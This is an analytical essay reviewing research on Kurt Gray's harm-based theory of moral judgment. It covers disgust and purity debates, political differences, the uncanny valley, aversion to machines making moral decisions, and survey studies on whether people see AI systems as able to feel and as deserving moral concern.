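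In a blog post, Schein and Gray report that judgments of harm and impurity correlate at 0.87, which they consider high enough to doubt that the two are distinct. Squaring 0.87 gives 0.76, so about a quarter of the variation in one is not shared with the other, though some of that is surely measurement error. But here too, completion would produce a strong correlation, and two things can correlate strongly without being the same.

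The two sides have also argued over a real-world case, genetically modified food. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 71 percent of American opponents wanted to prohibit it no matter how large the benefits or how small the risks. They called these people moral absolutists and argued that disgust drove their opposition. Gray and Schein reanalyzed the data in *No Absolutism Here* (2016). Among the 366 absolutists, perceived risk strongly predicted support for regulation (a coefficient of 0.56, compared with 0.41 among other participants), while disgust hardly did (0.08). Gray and Schein suggest that the original question asked people to imagine something they couldn't believe. Absolute opposition can also come from concern about harm. Most people would ban child prostitution "no matter how great the benefits" because it harms children.

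That comparison is persuasive, and it makes the 71 percent look much less impressive. The rest of the reanalysis is more mixed. According to the paper's subtitle, harm predicts moral judgment 30 times better than disgust, but that ratio concerns support for regulation. When Gray and Schein predicted moral opposition itself, disgust did predict it (0.54), though less strongly than risk (0.74) or anger (0.80). Disgust was also the best predictor of which opponents called themselves absolutists. And people who oppose these foods on principle may believe the foods are risky because they already oppose them, as with the death penalty. Researchers could test this by giving opponents evidence of safety that they accept and seeing how many change their minds.

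In the 2022 paper, Gray and colleagues used a drug to test the role of gut feelings. They gave 43 young adults propranolol, a beta-blocker that reduces bodily arousal, and gave 47 others a placebo. About two hours later, everyone rated acts for immorality, harm and grossness. The analysis covered seven everyday wrongs, such as cheating in class, and three unusual ones: having sex with a corpse, rubbing feces on a Bible, and eating a dog after it dies.

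In the placebo group, perceived harm predicted moral judgments of the everyday acts better than disgust did (0.34 against 0.20), but disgust was the stronger predictor for the unusual acts (0.74 against 0.24). Disgust also predicted how harmful the unusual acts seemed, but perceived harm did not predict how disgusting they seemed. Propranolol reduced the weight of disgust in judgments of the unusual acts from 0.74 to 0.47, a change that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). It did not make people more lenient overall.

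Gray's team compares harm and feeling to two horses pulling the same cart, and stresses that perceived harm contributed to moral judgments in every condition. This is true, and the lack of any direct effect of the drug counts against the idea that raw gut feelings drive moral judgment. But Haidt built his case on unusual acts like the ones tested here, and for these, perceived harm contributed less than feeling did. Gray answers that acts involving corpses and fouled Bibles are a tiny part of moral life. Three odd acts are too few to establish a separate purity foundation, and disgust isn't the same as a concern for purity. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that perceived harm alone explains how people judge these acts.

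### What cultures and parties disagree about

Gray expects people everywhere to condemn what they see as harmful, and to differ in where they see harm. Gray and Pratt (2025), in *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, review ethnography and laboratory research in support of this.

The most awkward evidence for dyadic morality comes from Emma Buchtel and colleagues (2015), who found that Chinese participants tied immorality more to incivility than to harm. According to Schein and Gray, these participants rated refusing an elderly person a bus seat as more immoral than murdering that person. Schein and Gray wonder whether the study measured politeness instead of morality, and what sort of "morality" could rank the two acts this way. They add that their own theory gives a role to norms, which vary across cultures.

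The doubt about politeness is plausible. If the word in the questionnaire was closer to "uncivilized" than to "immoral", the ranking is much less strange. Researchers could check by also asking which act deserves more blame and punishment. The appeal to norms is a bigger problem for the theory. If norms alone could make people rank an offense over a bus seat as worse than murder, culture would be changing more than where people see harm. Schein and Gray themselves call the cross-cultural prediction the theory's least tested. Piazza's findings with Greek students raise a smaller version of the problem, because the students judged an act to be worse when it showed disrespect for authority, even after the researchers accounted for pain and injustice.

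Gray's group has studied American politics much more closely. Schein and Gray reported in 2015 that liberals and conservatives differed significantly in only 12 percent of their analyses. Haidt, Graham and Ditto object that the samples had between 79 and 111 people, and that the conservative group included everyone who didn't identify as liberal, even moderates. Small samples and mixed groups each make a real difference easier to miss.

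*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026), which Gray co-authored, makes a stronger case from twelve studies. The researchers measured "assumptions of vulnerability", people's beliefs about who is especially open to harm and mistreatment. The targets fell into four clusters: the environment, the "othered" (such as immigrants and racial minorities), the powerful (such as chief executives) and the divine (such as the Bible). Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives see vulnerability as more evenly spread. These assumptions predicted moral judgments and charitable behavior, and they usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. When the researchers changed the assumptions experimentally, moral evaluations changed too.

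The experiments matter most here because they show that beliefs about vulnerability affect judgment, rather than only resulting from it. They don't rule out other causes, and "usually better" only describes relative strength. Haidt, Graham and Ditto had also objected to the earlier studies, saying that Gray only shifts the question to why the two sides see harm in different places. For immigrants or the police, experience and news coverage could plausibly explain the difference. It's less clear what people mean when they call a Bible vulnerable. They might picture God or the faithful suffering, as Gray would expect, or they might just mean that the book is sacred.

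Womick and colleagues think people could argue more productively about who is vulnerable than about basic values, according to the University at Buffalo (2026). Gray made a similar appeal to general readers in *Outraged* (2025), which covers why people fight over morality and how they might find common ground. Ethics Unwrapped's *Why Are We All Outraged*, a review from the University of Texas, strongly recommends the book as a manual for bridging the political divide. The reviewers still worry that a television channel can drown out other evidence by endlessly repeating the story of one girl murdered by an immigrant. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, is more skeptical. He accepts that supporters and opponents of Israel each see their own side as vulnerable, but doubts that hearing each other's stories will calm them. He notes that America's conflicts with Imperial Japan, Nazi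 Germany and the Soviet Union did not end through mutual understanding. Kling's objection is more to Gray's remedy than to his psychology, since two sides could share one moral template and still have good reason to fear each other.

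## Machines as wrongdoers and as victims

The agent and the patient in Gray's template need not be human. In the 2007 mind survey, people gave the robot Kismet a moderate amount of agency and hardly any experience. If people see machines in general this way, they should find it fairly easy to cast one as a wrongdoer and hard to cast one as a victim. Gray and Wegner also asked how people react when a machine seems to have experience, which they expect it to lack.

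### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they look almost human and become unnerving. Mori called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a humanlike face disturbs people because it makes them see experience in something they believe can't feel.

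They first showed about 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 12 seconds of video of a robot called Kaspar. Some people saw its face and others saw only its wiring, filmed from behind. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), unease averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also attributed slightly more experience to Kaspar (1.71 against 1.30), but no more agency. These scores are low, and most people who saw the face were close to "not at all" uneasy. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching. Two views of one robot can't reveal an uncanny valley, which would take a series of robots whose appeal falls and then recovers as they become more humanlike.

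In the second experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer. Unease averaged 3.27 among those told it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, 1.36 among those told it could plan and control itself, and 1.22 among those told it was an ordinary but very powerful computer. In the third, 44 people read about a man, who caused more unease if he couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than if he couldn't plan (1.98) or was normal (1.88). Gray and Wegner concluded that people are "happy to have robots that do things, but not feel things", and that a human without feelings unnerves them because he also violates a basic expectation.

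With about 15 people in each group, the averages are imprecise, but a gap of two points on a five-point scale is very unlikely to be chance. It is less clear how the gap relates to the uncanny valley. Karl MacDorman, who studies reactions to humanlike robots, objected in 2024 that describing a machine as sentient tests how people react to an idea, not to an appearance. The idea of a computer that gets hungry might disturb people as a ghost story does, whatever the computer looks like. When MacDorman led people to attribute more sentience to the same robots, they did not find the robots eerier.

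Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) had already replicated the second experiment's main result in four online experiments. Their participants found robots with the ability to feel the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan, and then robots that were mere tools. The effect was weaker when the robots worked in nursing, perhaps because people expect nurses to have some feeling. But these participants, too, only read descriptions of robots, so the replication doesn't answer MacDorman's objection.

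Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021), in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, come closer to answering him. They showed the two views of Kaspar to 782 Americans, half of whom first read that robots cannot feel and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits". Those who read this felt less uneasy (2.01 against 2.37 on a seven-point scale). So what people believe about a robot's feelings can change how creepy it seems, contrary to what MacDorman found.

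The effect sizes support MacDorman's view, though. The passage lowered perceived experience by 0.61 points and unease by 0.36. Seeing the face instead of the wiring raised perceived experience by 0.32 points but raised unease by 0.79. If the passage reduced unease entirely by lowering perceived experience, then each point of perceived experience corresponds to about 0.6 points of unease. The extra experience people saw in the face would account for about 0.19 of the 0.79 points, or roughly a quarter, and most of the unease would have to come from something else about the face. Gray and Wegner had already mentioned odd facial features as another cause in 2012. They also noted that monkeys seem to show the uncanny valley, which suggests that it doesn't always depend on perceiving a mind.

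### Whether machines may decide

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray examined how people judge machines that make choices about human lives. In one of their stories, a car has hit a child called Jason and damaged his spinal cord. Surgery could save him from paralysis but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. Participants from the United States and Canada rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for Dr. Jones or HealthComp to make such decisions.

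| Decision in Bigman and Gray's studies | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery, and Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Surgery, and Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the human even when the machine's decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people see machines as lacking a full mind. Participants rated the machines as having less agency and far less experience than humans, and in several of the studies these two ratings statistically accounted for the whole difference in how permissible they found it for a human or a machine to decide.

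That explanation rests mostly on correlations. In the one study that tried to change perceived experience, HealthComp either spoke expressively and described its emotions, or spoke flatly and said it had none. Permissibility ratings barely differed (2.43 against 2.29, not statistically significant). Bigman and Gray speculate that the emotional machine was also creepier, which would have cancelled the benefit. The test was also weak, because even the emotional HealthComp scored only 1.95 out of 5 on perceived experience.

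It is a little surprising that experience matters here, because in the 2007 mind survey, judgments about who deserved punishment correlated with agency and hardly with experience. But the qualities people want in someone who makes a decision can differ from those they require before blaming someone for it. Few people, for example, would appoint a man without compassion to a parole board, but most would still blame him if he ruled cruelly.

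People are also more willing to let a machine decide when they can see that it outperforms a human. When participants chose between Dr. Jones and HealthComp, and both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent chose the machine. When HealthComp's rate was 95 percent, 72 percent did. But when other participants each rated only one decider, they scored the 95 percent machine slightly lower (2.63) than the 75 percent doctor (2.94), though that difference could be due to chance. Bigman and Gray add that they tested only moral decisions, so people may dislike handing any important decision to a machine.

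Seven years later, Gray's group obtained seemingly opposite results. In 2025 Danica Dillion, Gray and colleagues reported that Americans rated ethical advice from the language model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. Gray, Pratt and Devine (2025) titled an article *AI is More Moral than You*.

An earlier result suggests how both findings could be true. In 2018 Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people to choose who should decide about Jason's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp. Most people were already willing to let a machine advise, provided that a human made the final decision and could reject the advice.

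But the machines changed as well. HealthComp was an invented "statistics-based computer system", and in 2018 hardly anyone had discussed a moral problem with a computer. Repeating the surgery study with a current language model, once as adviser and once as decider, would help separate the two explanations. People who rate the advice highly also may not see the adviser as a moral agent, just as readers can find good advice in an ethics book without holding the book responsible.

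### Whom people blame

In *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019), Bigman, Waytz and colleagues predicted that people will blame a robot more for harm if it seems to understand the situation, act intentionally and be free to do otherwise, or if it looks human. They also expected people to blame modern neural networks more than older programs, because unpredictable behavior seems more like free will.

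The prediction closest to Gray's theory comes from dyadic completion, the idea that people who see suffering look for someone who intended it. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian, completion predicts that people will look for a mind behind the death. The manufacturer is an obvious candidate because people already think of companies as able to plan and intend. If no person or company comes to mind, they should turn to the car, and the worse the damage, the more intention they should see in it.

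Dyadic completion doesn't predict how people will divide blame among several candidates. Bigman and colleagues add the idea that responsibility is often zero-sum, so the more people blame whoever did the damage directly, the less they blame whoever gave the orders. Companies and governments could then avoid blame by shifting it to their robots. This is a reasonable worry, but the article offers predictions and no new experiments, and people sometimes blame both the soldier and the officer who gave the order. Public anger at a car also wouldn't show that its manufacturer was innocent, because actual responsibility depends on what the company knew and did.

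### Machines as patients

To find out whether people could see an AI system as a victim, researchers first have to ask whether people think it feels anything. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) ran nationally representative surveys of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. They found considerable moral concern for the well-being of AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, asking them directly about experience in AI systems (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel things, such as pleasure or pain, from one's own viewpoint. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had it was 1 percent among researchers and 5 percent among the public. For 2034, the medians rose to 25 percent among researchers and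 30 percent among the public, and for 2100 to 70 and 60 percent.

Respondents then imagined an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience. On Gray's account, people should see such a system mainly as a moral patient. Yet strong majorities of both groups agreed that it should have responsibilities, such as being accountable for its actions and treating others well. Support for protecting it was weaker, and both groups were divided over whether to protect its welfare for its own sake. They supported protecting animals and the environment far more. Respondents may have favored giving the system responsibilities over protecting it partly because protecting it could ask more of people. Still, they didn't treat a capacity to feel as a reason to expect less of the machine as an agent.

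*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, presented at a conference in April 2026, tests the link between the two capacities more directly. Across its experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, an autonomous Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations, while a sentient Corion felt intense pleasure. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime.

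Making Corion more of an agent made it seem more able to feel, which is the opposite of what would happen if typecasting applied to mental capacities. In the first experiment, people who read about an autonomous Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read that it had no autonomy. In the second, the sentient Corion scored about 37 points higher on autonomy than the non-sentient one. Two later experiments described both capacities explicitly, so participants had less to infer. The effects were much smaller but in the same direction.

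A defender of typecasting could reasonably reply that typecasting follows from moral roles, such as villain or hero, and that Corion does nothing especially good or bad. A proper test would have Corion cheat or save a colleague, then ask people how much it would suffer from an unrelated injury. The existing Corion results count against a general trade-off between seeing agency and seeing experience in AI, which is the version that would matter most for how people treat AI systems. Until someone runs the proper test, they don't count against the narrower claim about moral roles.

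The researchers also measured moral concern for AI in general, for example by asking whether robots and AIs deserve respect. Describing Corion as autonomous or as sentient tended to increase this concern. In the two experiments that varied both capacities, sentience had the larger effect, though neither capacity explained more than about 4 percent of the variation. In the last and largest experiment, people who read that Corion had both capacities showed no more concern than people who read that it had only one. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three. The researchers suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT may have changed how people react to the idea of a sentient machine.

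Corion is fictional, but in a 2026 study Banks and Li had people talk to an actual AI companion. Participants read that the companion, called Jackie, either had a "deep mind and emotion" or had no mind at all, then chatted with it for 15 minutes through Replika, an app built to seem warm. Afterward they rated Jackie's agency at 3.92 out of 7 on average and its experience, or ability to feel, at 2.29. Both ratings were slightly lower than those they had given AI in general before the chat.

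The two dimensions did matter for companionship, in different ways. People who had already attributed more agency to AI were more likely to think Jackie could inspire or improve them. Those who had attributed more experience to AI were more likely to think they could feel in tune with it. So agency, and not only apparent feeling, contributed to Jackie's appeal as a companion. But Banks and Li measured companionship, not moral concern, and someone can enjoy Jackie's company without believing it would be wrong to delete it.

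### Whether perceived experience settles perceived status

Gray's early work suggests that people grant a being moral status, meaning concern for its own sake, to the extent that they think it can feel. The Corion experiments complicate this, because autonomy also increased moral concern. Some of that effect may still have depended on perceived feeling, since the autonomous Corion also seemed more sentient.

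Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin raised a different problem in 2014. They found that people grant less moral standing to creatures they consider dangerous, even after accounting for how much people think those creatures can feel, so perceived experience can't fully explain moral standing. According to typecasting, people see wrongdoers as less able to suffer, but that wouldn't explain why they grant a dangerous animal less standing than a gentle one they think feels just as much.

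For AI, the two influences could conflict. In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and only 14 percent disagreed. Someone who became convinced that an AI system could suffer might therefore feel both more concern for it and more fear of it. Piazza, Landy and Goodwin's result suggests that the fear would lower the moral standing that person gave it. Researchers could test this by describing equally sentient systems, some harmless and some dangerous, and asking participants what people owe to each.

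### Why perceived status is not evidence of actual status

All these studies measure what people think about machines. Whether a machine has moral status depends on what the machine is like and which features matter morally, and the ratings are poor evidence about either.

People's impressions of a machine's feelings change too easily to be reliable, even when the machine stays the same. People attributed more feeling to Kaspar when they saw its face than when they saw its back, though its circuits were the same. Yam and colleagues tested their passage about silicon circuits, stating without evidence that robots can't feel, on 91 people. Agreement that robots should have human rights fell from 18 to 13 on a 100-point scale.

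People's impressions are some evidence of whether an animal is suffering, but the cues people rely on are much less reliable for language models. A dog that yelps and limps is usually in pain. Yelping is a good sign of pain in dogs because dogs and humans inherited similar bodies and similar reactions to injury. A language model learns from human writing, including a great deal of writing about pain, so it can produce convincing descriptions of suffering whether or not it suffers.

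Low ratings are no better as evidence that a machine feels nothing. Bigman and Gray point out that people have denied full minds to animals and to members of other races. Those denials didn't reduce the victims' ability to suffer. The AI researchers' median estimate of 1 percent deserves more weight than a stranger's first impression of a robot, but it is still an opinion about a question on which experts disagree. The respondents seemed to know this. Both groups gave a median answer of 60 percent when asked how likely it was that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience.
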